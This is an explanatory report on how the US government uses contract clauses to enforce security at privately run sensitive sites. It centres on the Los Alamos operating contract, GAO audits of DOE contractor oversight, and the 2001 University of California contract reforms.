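# Using government contracts to enforce security at privately run sensitive facilities

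## Why does the government secure private sites by contract?

The United States government does much of its most sensitive work at privately run sites. Universities and companies operate the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, private shipyards build its nuclear submarines, and small engineering firms keep restricted military drawings on their own computers. Much of the security at these sites, from the guards at the gate to the settings on the computers, is required by the contracts under which the government pays for the work. An operator accepts these duties when it signs the contract, and it can avoid them by declining the work.

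In nuclear weapons work, the practice dates from the Second World War. The Army Corps of Engineers, which ran the Manhattan Project, needed physicists and chemical engineers quickly and had few of its own, so it contracted with institutions that already employed them. The University of California took on Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the weapons work, kept hiring outside operators, and its eventual successor, the Department of Energy (DOE), still does. DOE's *Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) describes these contracts as central to the department's business model and dates their formal name to a 1983 memorandum. The guide's 2007 edition traces the contracts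 themselves back to the Corps of Engineers and the commission.

The Department of Energy (DOE) could hardly operate without contractors now. Its Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up contamination from decades of weapons production, spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracting, and the office's contractors employ more than 25,000 people. These figures come from *DOE Contracting* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress.

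### Four kinds of site

Los Alamos is still the clearest case of a government-owned site with a private operator. The Energy Department owns the laboratory, and an outside organisation employs the people who work there. When GAO's *Mission Support Challenges Remain at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004) appeared, the University of California had been the operator for more than 50 years, and the department had rewritten the contract to try to fix the laboratory's management. The department hires the operator under a management and operating contract. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), part of the government-wide rulebook for purchasing, such a contract suits long-term work that has to be done in government facilities, for instance because private firms cannot or will not use their own. It also suits work in which the government must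 keep a "special, close relationship" with the operator over matters such as safety and security. Because the department owns the laboratory, it can dismiss the operator and keep the site, which the customer of a private plant cannot do.

Electric Boat, part of General Dynamics, builds nuclear submarines for the Navy at its own shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, but the government decides whether classified information may go there. The company needs a facility clearance, a government finding that it may hold classified information, and must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the common rulebook for cleared firms. The government also considers foreign ownership when it decides whether to grant a clearance. *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, describes a May 2026 Defense Department proposal to extend these ownership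 reviews to contracts above $5 million even where the work is entirely unclassified, with a general exception for commercial products and services. The proposal is not yet final.

The Air Force drawings that a machine shop uses to cut aircraft parts can be controlled unclassified information (CUI), even if the shop never handles classified material. Law or policy requires the shop to protect CUI, including on its own network. Defence contracts impose this duty through a standard clause on safeguarding information and reporting cyber incidents. The Defense Department has since added a certification programme, CMMC, to check suppliers before awarding contracts. The government may have no presence at the shop, and the shop may do most of its business with other customers.

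A university laboratory that studies dangerous viruses on a grant from the National Institutes of Health is even further from the Los Alamos model. A grant supports research that serves a public purpose, whereas a contract buys goods or services for the government's own use. The government's purchasing rules therefore do not apply to the grant, and any security conditions are set in the terms of the award.

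### How a contract differs from a regulation

Commercial nuclear power plants, by contrast, are secured through licensing. Constellation Energy owns the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania and sells its electricity. To run the plant, it needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors. Like every owner of a power reactor, it must follow security rules that require armed guards, barriers, background checks and periodic mock attacks. The NRC normally has to publish a proposal and take public comment before changing these rules, though it can issue orders faster. An owner that breaks the rules can be fined or, in extreme cases, lose its licence. Owners would have to follow the rules even if they turned down federal money.

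A contract condition binds only a firm that has accepted the money, so a company with plenty of other customers can avoid the duty by giving up the sale. The parties can bargain over the wording before they sign and amend it afterwards. The usual clauses also let the government order some changes on its own, but it must then compensate the contractor for the extra cost. If the firm breaches a condition, the government can respond much as a dissatisfied customer would, by withholding part of the fee, recording a poor rating that counts against the firm in later competitions, declining to extend the contract, or ending it. Grant conditions are similar in that they bind only the recipient, and the agency's main recourse is to withhold payments or terminate the award.

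In practice, contracts and regulation overlap. A contractor often cannot negotiate a security clause, because a regulation requires the agency to include it. Congress has also written penalties that are applied through the contract. Section 234B of the Atomic Energy Act provides for a cut in the contractor's fee when the contractor or any of its employees violates a rule on protecting classified information. Under DOE's *970.0404-2 General*, a section of the department's purchasing rules, the laboratory contracts include that provision through a clause on conditional payment of fee. Universities can be subject to both systems at once. If the virus laboratory also keeps anthrax bacteria, it generally has to register under the federal rules on dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the research.

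The government still has reasons to prefer contracts. At a site it owns, it wants more say than a regulator has. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials who award a management and operating contract should make sure that it gives the government "broad and continuing rights to involve itself" in technical and managerial decisions. At sites it does not own, an agency can often use the government's existing buying power without waiting for a new statute. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes this case. It credits that buying power with turning the federal cybersecurity framework into a de facto standard among governments and industries worldwide, and recommends procurement rules to hold suppliers of AI systems to good practice. This approach works only to the extent that suppliers want the government's business.

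The government also depends on its contractors, and threatening to dismiss one gives it little leverage if nobody else can run the site. Subpart 17.6 acknowledges that the government often has limited ability to hold a competition or replace the operator at government-owned sites, because the work there is so unusual. It directs officials to consider whether qualified bidders are likely to appear and how a change of operator would affect safety and national defence.

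### The purchasing rules and the contracting officer

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, dates from 1984 and governs how federal agencies buy goods and services. Much of it is instructions to officials on how to choose a contractor and which standard clauses to include. Agencies add their own supplements. The Defense Department's supplement, the DFARS, contains the clause that protects the machine shop's drawings. The Energy Department's is the DEAR. DOE's *917.600 Scope of subpart* places the special rules for laboratory operators in part 970 of the DEAR. Under DOE's *Part 917*, only the Secretary of Energy can decide to use a management and operating contract. The stated policy is open competition, and extending a contract without it requires a statutory justification and the Secretary's approval.

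Contracting officers turn these rules into obligations. Under the FAR's section *1.602-1 Authority*, they can enter into, administer and terminate contracts, but they can bind the government only within the authority their agency has delegated to them. Before signing, they must make sure that the contract meets every requirement of law and regulation. This matters for security because someone else usually understands the weakness. An inspector may find that a vault is badly guarded, but only a contracting officer can change or end the contract in response.

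The rulebook is undergoing its first comprehensive rewrite. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed rules in June. National Law Review's *FAR Council Launches “Revolutionary” Overhaul* (2026) puts that batch at more than 1,100 pages and says it moves toward fewer fixed procedures and more discretion for contracting officers. One proposal would create common rules on CUI for all agencies; contractors now deal mainly with the Defense Department's version. A second batch followed on 18 September. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that the council in charge of the regulation had by then issued eight of twelve planned proposals, and that virtually every agency was already working from interim text. MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government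 Systems* (2026) quotes a senior OMB official on 9 November describing the work as still "in the middle of being completed", with a revision of the grant rules also under way.

Two of the changes affect the sites described here. The codified FAR of March 2026 still contains the criteria for recognising a management and operating contract, but ExecutiveGov reports that the council removed them from the interim text. The September proposals would also make fixed-price contracts the default and require officials to justify any other type (ExecutiveGov, *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul*, 2026). The Energy Department's large cleanup contracts reimburse costs and pay a fee, so they would presumably need that justification.

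### Four parts of a working scheme

Any contract or grant that pays for security needs four things. It must state a requirement specific enough that both sides can tell whether the operator has met it. The government must have a way to check. Failure must carry a consequence that the operator would rather avoid. The operator must also have a duty to fix the problems a check finds, because a penalty alone doesn't fix them.

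All four can exist on paper and have little effect, as GAO's 2026 audit of three nuclear cleanup contracts illustrates. The audit covered "contractor assurance systems", the internal arrangements a contractor is supposed to use to find, report and correct its own problems in safety, security and compliance.

A DOE order sets the requirement and lists six elements that each system must have, including credible self-assessments and a documented process for ranking problems by seriousness. The contractor must send a description of its system to the contracting officer, typically within 60 to 180 days of award. But the order doesn't define an effective system or give measurable criteria for one, and this weakened the checking. DOE's field offices at Hanford and Idaho declared their contractors' systems effective, but GAO could not determine how they had reached that conclusion. The Los Alamos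 office did not reach a conclusion about its contractor's system. Headquarters was supposed to assess the field offices but had not carried out its scheduled assessments since 2020.

GAO found no evidence that the Idaho or Los Alamos offices had withheld any fee over a weak assurance system in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and the contracting officer at Hanford could not recall lowering a rating for one. The 2023 fee documents for Los Alamos listed the contractor's progress on its system as a strength. That same year, a review the contractor had commissioned found that the system was less mature than it should have been and that managers were pressing staff to rate problems as minor.

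The Hanford contractor checked how it had resolved 33 of its most serious issues and found that it had improperly closed and insufficiently documented 13 of them. At Idaho, 15 incidents over eight months, most during routine work, put workers at risk of excess radiation. An Idaho official pointed out that the system did eventually expose the pattern, but GAO replied that the problem had to recur 15 times before it did.

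Three contracts are a small sample, and GAO does not present them as representative. The failures mostly involved safety and training, so they are indirect evidence of how well these contractors would stop a thief or a spy. But a broader 2024 study by DOE's independent assessment office also found weaknesses. It looked at about 4,000 issues across nine sites and judged that contractors had managed a quarter of them inadequately.

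GAO put DOE's contract management on its High Risk List in 1990 because, it later explained, the department's poor oversight of contractors left it open to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement. In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science, which had improved, but kept Environmental Management and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme. In 2013 it narrowed the entry further, to those two offices' contracts and major projects, which GAO defines as projects over $750 million. The entry was still there in August 2026. Because it covers cost overruns and late projects as well as security, it is better evidence that the department has struggled to supervise its contractors than that security has been bad for 36 years. Supervision may also weaken. Environmental Management officials told GAO that, with staff short, they expect to rely more on the contractors'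 own assurance systems.

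## How is a binding security requirement written?

Triad National Security, a company formed by the research organisation Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, has run Los Alamos since 2018. Its contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), cited here by the title of its cover form, *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017), has a base period of five years and five one-year options. NNSA has amended it more than 200 times, often just to add funds.

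The main security clause takes up about four pages of the very long Los Alamos contract. It is a standard Energy Department clause, 952.204-2, which contracting officers insert wherever the work is likely to involve classified information. It gives Triad a duty "to protect all classified information, special nuclear material, and other DOE property". Special nuclear material is plutonium and enriched uranium. Triad must guard the classified items against sabotage, espionage, loss and theft. When the contract ends, it must return them unless the contracting officer lets it keep them, and it may not keep any special nuclear material.

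A duty like that would be hard to enforce on its own, because the two sides could argue indefinitely about how much protection is enough. The rest of the clause and several other clauses in the contract limit what they can argue about.

### Which rules apply, and which version

Triad agrees to follow DOE's security regulations and requirements "as incorporated into the contract". Most of the detail is in DOE directives, which are the department's orders on matters such as guard forces and the storage of documents. A directive becomes a contractual duty when the contracting officer adds it to the List of Applicable Directives, an appendix to the contract. If DOE issues a new order and nobody updates the list, Triad can fairly argue that it never agreed to the order. However, Triad must obey regulations whether or not they are listed.

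An older text of the same clause, in DOE's *Part 952. Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses*, bound contractors to the rules "in effect on the date of award". This made the right version easy to find, but taken alone it also froze the rules on that date, which is a poor fit for a contract that can run for ten years. The current wording allows the list of rules to change, but the list must then be kept up to date.

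Citing an outside standard can cause problems even in a careful contract. NNSA added a cybersecurity clause to Triad's contract in mid-2024 or later; an earlier edition of NNSA's *Solicitation, Offer and Award* doesn't contain it. For some of Triad's computer systems, the clause requires the security controls in Special Publication 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the version "in effect at the time the solicitation is issued". NNSA issued the Los Alamos solicitation in October 2017, when revision 1 was current. But the web link in the clause leads to revision 2, from 2020, and NIST had published revision 3 by May 2024. The clause also sets a deadline of twelve months after award. The award was in June 2018, so on a literal reading the deadline passed years before NNSA added the clause.

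NNSA presumably took this wording from a template for new contracts. The contracting officer can authorise another version, which probably solves the first problem in practice. A drafter could have avoided both problems by naming the revision and counting the twelve months from the amendment's date.

### What is covered

A security clause has to identify the information, places, systems and people it protects or restricts. The main clause first defines classified information by reference to the Atomic Energy Act and the executive order on classification, so the parties don't have to decide for themselves what information is sensitive.

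The cybersecurity clause covers any unclassified system, owned by the contractor or run for it, that "processes, stores, or transmits" controlled information belonging to the work. The advantage over a list of computers is that a laptop bought next year is covered as soon as someone copies a controlled file onto it. Compliance is harder to inspect, though, because the inspector first has to find out where the files have gone. The clause also separates systems that Triad runs on the government's behalf, which follow security rules elsewhere in the contract, from its other systems, which follow the NIST standard. Someone has to decide which group each system belongs to before anyone can check it.

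If Triad does contract work at another site, it must still comply with its own list of directives, along with any others that apply to its work there.

The main clause on personnel is quite specific. Nobody may see classified information or handle special nuclear material without the proper access authorisation, DOE's term for a personal security clearance. Before choosing an uncleared person for a job that needs a clearance, Triad must check the person's education, contact employers from the past three years, run a credit check, test for illegal drugs and, where the law allows, consult the local police. It must record the date of each review and who supplied information, and give these records to the local DOE security office on request. An auditor can therefore establish quickly whether Triad did the checks.

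### Facility clearance and foreign ownership

Both the company and its staff need approval. The operating manual for cleared firms, codified as 32 CFR part 117, sets the general rules. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for a facility clearance, on the ground that the company needs access to classified information for actual work. The company must be organised under American law and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager and the official in charge of its security must hold personal clearances.

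The company must also show that it is not under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to a degree that would endanger classified information. The test covers a foreign party's power to direct the company's affairs, even if the party has never used it. Companies disclose their foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income, among other things, on Standard Form 328.

A company with foreign investors can still be eligible if the government accepts measures that limit their influence. If a foreign shareholder has no right to appoint a director, a board resolution keeping that shareholder away from classified information may be enough. If the foreign shareholder has a board seat or controls the company, the government may require an agreement that puts cleared American outsiders on the board. Under the strictest arrangements, the voting trust and the proxy agreement, the foreign owner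 keeps its financial stake but hands most of its control to cleared American citizens. A statute that DOE cites in its facility clearance provision also bars companies controlled by a foreign government from national security contracts that need certain especially sensitive information, unless the Secretary of Energy grants a waiver.

Ownership can change after the contract is signed, so the Los Alamos clause makes the duty continuous. Triad must give written notice "immediately" of any change that would alter its answers on the form. DOE then considers any remedy Triad proposes and decides whether the change creates an undue risk. In the meantime, Triad must follow the contracting officer's written instructions.

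If the problem cannot be fixed, the remedy depends on fault. The contracting officer can terminate for default if Triad breaks the clause or brings in foreign control to get out of the contract. If Triad comes under foreign influence for some other reason and can't or won't mitigate it, the government can terminate for convenience. It then ends the work without blaming the contractor and normally pays the contractor's reasonable costs of closing down. This gives an honest contractor less reason to hide a takeover bid.

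### Subcontractors

The government has no direct contract with a subcontractor, so it usually cannot enforce a security duty against one unless the main contractor has written that duty into the subcontract. A flow-down clause requires the main contractor to do this. Triad's contract contains several such clauses, which vary in scope.

The main security clause must go into every subcontract, at any tier, whose workers need access authorisations. The wording may vary as long as it conforms "substantially" to the original. The subcontractor must already have a facility clearance or obtain one before Triad awards the work. The clauses on supply-chain tampering apply to all subcontracts, including those for commercial items. They also let the government order Triad to exclude a particular supplier. No federal court can review that order if it concerns weapons components or national security systems.

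The flow-down in the cybersecurity clause is harder to interpret. Triad must copy the clause unaltered into subcontracts for services that include "support for the Government's activities" in safeguarding information, cloud services and incident reporting. An engineering firm holding a few controlled drawings may not provide such a service. Under the same paragraph, Triad must also determine whether the information a subcontractor needs will require protection, which suggests that NNSA meant to include the firm. But a subcontractor's lawyer could argue otherwise. The drafter could have prevented this argument by applying the clause to any subcontractor that receives information that needs protection.

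Triad remains responsible for compliance with the listed directives "regardless of the performer of the work", so it cannot excuse a breach by blaming the subcontractor that caused it.

### Inspection and records

The Los Alamos contract gives the government about as much access as a contract can. Triad must give NNSA's overseers "complete access to facilities, information, and Contractor personnel", and NNSA alone decides how much oversight to do. DOE may inspect the work when and how it sees fit. The head of GAO, or a representative, can examine records of transactions under the contract and interview any employee about them. Triad's personnel policies must also provide for disciplining staff who obstruct a government inspection.

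The contract has a separate clause on access to records because a contractor can withhold records more easily than it can deny entry to a building. Most records that Triad creates in performing the contract belong to the government. Triad owns some categories, including personnel files, legal advice and correspondence with its parent organisations, but the government may inspect and copy even those at reasonable times. Without this clause, an investigation into a lost document could stall in a dispute over whether an employee's disciplinary file was private company property.

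Inspection rights create a risk for the government too. If inspectors visit every month and never object to a broken lock, the contractor may argue that they accepted it. To address this, NNSA uses an accountability clause that requires Triad to find and correct its own deficiencies, whether or not NNSA has evaluated that part of its work.

These terms suit a government-owned site. At a company's own plant, they would also give federal inspectors access to commercial work, so a supplier with other customers would probably want to limit inspectors to the rooms and records used for the contract.

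### Reporting and correcting failures

When Triad discovers a cybersecurity incident that affects controlled information, it must find out which computers, data and accounts were compromised and report to NNSA's Information Assurance Response Center. It must preserve images of the affected systems for at least a year, so that investigators can examine them, and give NNSA any further access it needs for forensic work.

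The clause refers to the response centre's standard operating procedure instead of stating how many hours Triad has. Contractors can request the procedure by email. Keeping the details in one document lets NNSA revise them without amending every contract, but readers can't tell from the contract alone whether a two-day delay is a breach. The Defense Department's equivalent clause has long set a limit of 72 hours. Even with a fixed limit, it can be unclear when the clock starts. "Discovery" could mean when an analyst sees an odd log entry or when a manager confirms a theft, which may be weeks later.

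A corrective action plan is the contractor's written commitment to fix a reported weakness. A useful plan identifies the cause, names the person responsible, sets a date, provides for temporary protection until the permanent fix is ready, and states how somebody will confirm that the fix worked. Confirmation is easy to neglect, as the improperly closed issues at Hanford showed.

The Los Alamos contract gives the government different powers to correct problems in different situations. With NNSA's approval, Triad may replace a directive with a commercial standard that works as well. If the substitute later proves unsatisfactory, the contracting officer will require a corrective action and can specify what it is, including a return to the original directive. The wording is softer for supply-chain risks, where the parties will seek "mutually agreeable corrective actions", although failure to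 resolve a risk can lead to termination. The contracting officer can also require Triad to remove a careless employee from the work, with the approval of the Secretary or the head of NNSA.

None of these provisions sets a number of days for the repair. Under the clause on conditional payment of fee, Triad's fee can be reduced if it fails to report promptly or to correct in a timely way, but "promptly" and "timely" are also open to dispute.

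### Changing the rules, and who pays

Threats can change during the life of a contract, so the government needs a way to alter the requirements without Triad's consent. At Los Alamos, the contracting officer can revise the list of directives at any time but must first give Triad written notice of the planned change. Triad then has 30 days to report how the change would affect cost, schedule and technical work, and to identify conflicts with other contract terms. If the officer decides to proceed, he or she must notify Triad at least 30 days before the change takes effect. A separate clause allows the officer to add or replace contract clauses when law, regulation or certain policies change.

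Day-to-day instructions are more limited. NNSA's technical representatives can redirect work in writing, but they cannot change the terms of the contract or authorise extra cost. If Triad believes an instruction goes too far, it can suspend the instruction and ask the contracting officer to decide. These rules protect both sides if a security specialist informally orders an expensive new system.

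The government bears most of the cost of a new requirement, because it reimburses Triad's allowable expenses. Triad gets no additional profit. Its maximum fee for the second option year is about $50.8 million, on estimated costs of $2.2 billion, and the parties have agreed that changes ordered by the government will not increase it. (The clause on directives does mention a possible fee adjustment. But the contract also includes a standard order of precedence that ranks the schedule, where the no-increase term appears, above the general clauses, so the refusal probably prevails.)

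Under a fixed-price contract, the same order would start a negotiation. The contractor would normally ask for a higher price to cover the work and a reasonable profit, and might dispute whether the order added a requirement or only enforced one it had already agreed to. Such disputes would become more common if fixed prices became the default, as the September 2026 proposals intend.

Another approach is to let the contractor leave when the requirements change. A 1994 clause that DOE used to restrict dealings with sensitive foreign countries allowed the department to add countries by written notice. A contractor that could not accept the new restriction could stop work on 60 days' notice, on the terms of a termination for convenience. This arrangement is reasonable for a university research project, but it would be dangerous at a laboratory that holds large amounts of plutonium.

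### A fence, or a result?

A drafter can write a prescriptive requirement, which specifies what the contractor must install, or a performance requirement, which specifies what the contractor must achieve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for civilian sites contain both. Their prescriptive definition of a physical barrier describes a fence at least eight feet high, counting the barbed wire on top, and specifies the thickness of the wire and the angle of the brackets. The rules also set a performance requirement that the plant's whole protective system defend against a "design basis threat", an attacking force whose size, weapons and skills the government has defined in advance.

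When a contract sets a minimum height for a fence, an inspector can check it with a tape measure. If the fence is too low, the contractor is in breach even if no intruder has ever come near it, and there is little to dispute. The contractor also knows what to build and can price it. But if a fence of the required height fails to stop an intruder, the contractor has still done what it promised, and the government has little to complain about under that term because it chose the fence. Prescriptive rules also become outdated, and a contractor may keep paying for an obsolete device because the contract still lists it.

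A performance requirement makes the contractor think about the whole system, including whether guards respond to alarms. The contractor may also find a cheaper or better method than the government would have chosen. But the government can't measure the result by inspection alone. It has to stage attacks, and the two sides may then disagree about whether the mock attackers were realistic, whether the guards knew the date, and whether one defeat in five exercises is a breach of contract. The government also has to write a description of the attacker, which will be secret and need revision. A small firm may have no way to test itself against such an attacker, and a government buyer without skilled testers has to rely on the contractor's opinion.

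Prescriptive wording can be imprecise. Triad's contract includes the basic federal clause on contractor computer systems, which lists 15 controls. One requires escorting visitors, and a witness can confirm whether that happened. Another requires correcting system flaws "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline, so compliance is harder to judge.

The Los Alamos contract mixes the approaches. NNSA sets the work and the requirements, and Triad uses its "expertise and ingenuity" to choose among acceptable ways of meeting them. If Triad fails to comply, NNSA may tell it how to do the work. This seems a sensible default where the government has enough staff to notice such failures.

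### Rewriting "maintain adequate security"

Suppose an engineering company keeps classified design files in its own building, under a contract whose only security term requires it to "maintain adequate security". A laptop disappears. The company replies that the laptop was at an employee's home, outside the building it had agreed to secure. It adds that its locks are normal for the industry, that it was still investigating when the agency heard about the loss, and that nobody has shown that a spy has the files. Each reply is at least arguable, because the clause rules none of them out.

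The table turns the duty into one that an official could enforce. The wording is illustrative, and a real contract would add definitions.

| Addition | Possible wording | Disputes it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "This clause covers Building 12, every device that holds the design files wherever it is, and every person with access to either, including subcontractors' staff." | Whether a laptop at home counts, and whether the company answers for a cleaner employed by another firm |
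| Standard | "The contractor shall meet the controls in Attachment A, version 3. The contracting officer may substitute a later version on 60 days' notice and shall adjust the price for reasonable added cost." | Whether ordinary commercial practice is enough, which version applies, and who pays for an upgrade |
| Evidence | "Each quarter the contractor shall deliver its entry logs, device inventory and test results. The government may inspect and repeat any test without notice." | Whether the company's word is sufficient, and whether it can turn inspectors away |
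| Deadline | "The contractor shall report a suspected loss within 24 hours after any employee learns of it, submit a corrective action plan within 10 days, and complete repairs within 45 days unless the contracting officer extends the time in writing." | Whether the company could finish investigating before it reported, and how long a weakness may stay open |
| Consequence | "If the contractor misses a requirement or deadline, the government may withhold 5 percent of each payment until it has verified the correction, whether or not the files have been compromised." | Whether the government must prove harm before it acts, and whether a promise to fix the problem releases the money |

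The requirement covers the files wherever they are, as well as the building, so it applies to the missing laptop. The 24-hour period starts when any employee first learns of the incident, so the company can't delay it by keeping managers uninformed. This rule will also produce some false alarms, and the agency needs people to handle them.

The parties can still disagree over whether a loss was "suspected" or an added cost "reasonable", and a contracting officer who grants every extension will make the 45-day deadline meaningless. If Attachment A lists only locks and software settings, the company could comply with every item and still lose the files to an employee who photographs the screen. The drafter could address this by adding a performance test to the attachment, for example that a government tester with an ordinary employee's access must be unable to remove a marked file undetected.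 If the company failed the test, it would have to correct the weakness even if every listed measure was in place.

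## Did rewriting the University of California's contracts fix security at the weapons laboratories?

In January 2001 the Energy Department tried to reform two nuclear weapons laboratories by rewriting the contracts under which the University of California ran them. The university had operated Los Alamos since 1943 and Lawrence Livermore since 1952, and had never had to compete for either. Security scandals in 1999 and 2000 persuaded the department that the old terms were too weak.

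### A spy case and two missing hard drives

In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that Los Alamos had dismissed Wen Ho Lee, who wrote computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The FBI suspected him of passing secrets to China, largely on circumstantial evidence. Lee spent 278 days in prison and went free in September 2000 after pleading guilty to one count of downloading classified information. The judge said the government's actions had embarrassed the nation. But *History's Coils* (Pelfrey 2018), a history of the university's weapons work, concludes that Lee had probably committed the most serious security breach at the laboratories in three decades, whether or not he was a spy.

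The case also exposed confusion about who was in charge of security. John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, had known about the investigation for more than a year, but the FBI told him to leave Lee in his post and not to tell other university officials. The university's president therefore knew nothing of the suspected leak, even though the university had a contractual duty to protect the secrets. In June 1999 a presidential advisory panel under Warren Rudman, a former senator, criticised the laboratories but was harshest about the Energy Department.

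Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted Browne to dismiss several people over the affair, because they worked for the university and Richardson could not fire them himself. He made the demand in front of reporters and a television camera at a restaurant in Santa Fe, and Browne refused.

Security at Los Alamos then improved quickly, at least by official accounts. Browne told the university's governing board in July 2000 that the laboratory had cut the number of places where it stored classified weapon parts from 105 to 22 and strengthened its guard force. Within eight months both laboratories had earned the department's highest security ratings, according to the minutes of the UC Regents' *Committee on Oversight of the Department of Energy Laboratories* (2000).

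By the time Browne spoke, Los Alamos had already lost two classified hard drives. They belonged to a team that advises on disabling nuclear devices in an emergency. Browne learned on 1 June 2000 that they were missing from their vault, three weeks after some of his employees found out. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on 16 June, apparently untouched.

Browne argued that the laboratory had followed the department's rules and that the rules were too loose. After the Cold War the government had stopped requiring a strict count of every classified item. In March 1999 Browne and the directors of Livermore and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, formally asked the department to restore the stricter accounting for its most sensitive material, but received no reply. The department maintained that nothing had prevented the university from doing more than the rules required. Browne had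 an obvious interest in blaming the rules, and loose rules don't explain why employees kept quiet for three weeks, since laboratory protocol already required them to report a loss to the director immediately.

### Richardson orders new contracts

On 30 June 2000 Richardson told John Gordon, head of the newly created NNSA, to recommend changes to the university's contracts. One option was to move security from the university to a specialist firm, but Pelfrey reports that this got no support in Congress. Madelyn Creedon, who oversaw the weapons programme, said officials wanted to keep the university "on the hook", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOE Authorizes Restructuring of Lab Contracts*.

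Under Gordon's plan, which Richardson accepted in October, the university would appoint a vice president to supervise the laboratories, bring in outside experts on security and facility operations, and set up a senior council on management. If it also agreed to further performance requirements, the department would extend its contracts by three years, to September 2005. These terms appear in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Richardson Accepts Recommendations for Improving Security at Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (2000).

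The university would thus receive the extension when it accepted the new duties, before it had shown it could carry them out. Representative John Dingell, a leading critic of the laboratories, called the plan "business as usual". The department defended the extra years as a way to keep scientists from leaving and to give the reforms time to work.

The two sides signed on 18 January 2001, two days before the Clinton administration ended, according to a report in UCLA's student newspaper (Parke 2001, *Regents sign contract, keep charge of labs amid transition*). Billy Tauzin, the Republican chair of the House energy committee, had asked for a delay. He accused Gordon of tying the new administration to a flawed contract and questioned whether the signing was legal, since the department had to notify Congress at least 60 days before awarding such a contract without competition. NNSA replied that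 it had given Congress the information. Parke (2001) reports both positions in *UC-managed lab cited as contract under suspicion*.

### What the university agreed to

The main addition was Appendix O, a list of performance levels and specific tasks that applied for two years. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) described it to employees in a newsletter as covering six areas:

- management accountability
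- security
- facility operations
- replacing staff with critical skills
- project and construction management
- evaluation and self-assessment

Livermore later counted only five initiatives and left out evaluation and self-assessment, which may have been the method of grading the others.

Until then, the university's fee had depended on a points system in Appendix F of the contract. In 2001 a laboratory could earn up to 1,000 points, with 500 for science, 400 for operations and administration, and 100 for overall management. Good science could therefore make up for weak security. GAO's 2004 report also found that earlier contracts had contained dozens of separate objectives, so failing one barely affected the fee.

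Appendix O was designed to prevent this. NNSA graded it pass or fail, and the laboratories had to pass before NNSA would consider paying any of the performance-based "at-risk" fee, up to $8.6 million, that they had earned under Appendix F. NNSA also scored the two laboratories together, so a failure at Los Alamos could cost Livermore money too. This gave each laboratory a reason to help the other, although Livermore's managers had no authority over security at Los Alamos.

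The university could lose its fee over a serious incident even if it passed Appendix O. The department set up three tiers for safety and security incidents, and an incident in the top tier could reduce the performance fee by up to 100 percent. The newsletter's two examples of such incidents, both from 2000, were the loss of the hard drives and an accident that exposed eight workers to plutonium, one of them at five times the annual limit.

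The contracts also gave the department more say over personnel. The head of NNSA could order the removal of the top laboratory manager for performance failures, with the Energy Secretary's approval, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department And University of California Extend Management Contracts For Defense Labs* (2001). After such an order, the university had 60 days to propose another solution. Richardson had lacked this power in Santa Fe. The department had to respect state employment law when using it, and could not use it to obstruct advice to the president or Congress on whether the nuclear stockpile was sound.

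Most of the other duties had clear end points. The university had to hire security and project management subcontractors to assess the laboratories and help them improve. Los Alamos had until mid-April 2001 to bring in a firm with experience of running commercial nuclear facilities, and until the end of 2002 to fully implement its new security management programme. By May 2001 the university had hired its first vice president for laboratory management (*UC Hires Exec to Oversee 3 Labs*, Los Angeles Times, 2001). The vice president had to review progress with the department every quarter.

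An official could check most of these items quickly, which made them easy to enforce. But the university could hire the consultants and appoint the vice president without anyone testing whether an employee could still walk out with a hard drive.

In October 2001, nine months after the signing, NNSA gave the laboratories a "pass" on all five initiatives, including security, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab earns overall grade of outstanding for science, management, operations* (2002). At the end of fiscal year 2002, NNSA decided that the laboratories had met every requirement and ended Appendix O.

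### How much money was at stake

GAO's report puts the laboratories' combined budget for fiscal year 2003 at $2.3 billion in the summary and $2.9 billion in the main text. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the report's separate budgets for the two laboratories add up to $2.85 billion.

| Fiscal year 2003 | Los Alamos | Livermore | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1.65 billion | $1.2 billion | $2.85 billion |
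| Guaranteed fee | $3.5 million | $2.8 million | $6.3 million |
| At-risk fee | $5.2 million | $4.3 million | $9.5 million |
| At-risk fee as a share of budget | 0.32% | 0.36% | 0.33% |

The Los Alamos newsletter doesn't make clear whether the $8.6 million covered one laboratory or both, but the 2003 fees suggest both. If so, losing all of it would have cost the university about $3 for every $1,000 that the laboratories spent.

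The university also had no shareholders to pay. It used the fee for research connected with the laboratories, for costs the government would not reimburse, and for a reserve. Losing the fee would have hurt some research programmes and embarrassed the university, but the government would still have reimbursed the laboratories' allowable costs. Losing the contracts would have hurt the university much more, but the department had just extended them to 2005.

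### What GAO found three years later

GAO's 2004 audit is the most detailed study of what the new contracts achieved, but it did not cover security because other GAO teams were examining it. The audit instead covered "mission support", which includes construction, maintenance, nuclear safety and business administration. Its findings show how well the contracts worked for running a laboratory in general, but are only indirect evidence about protecting secrets.

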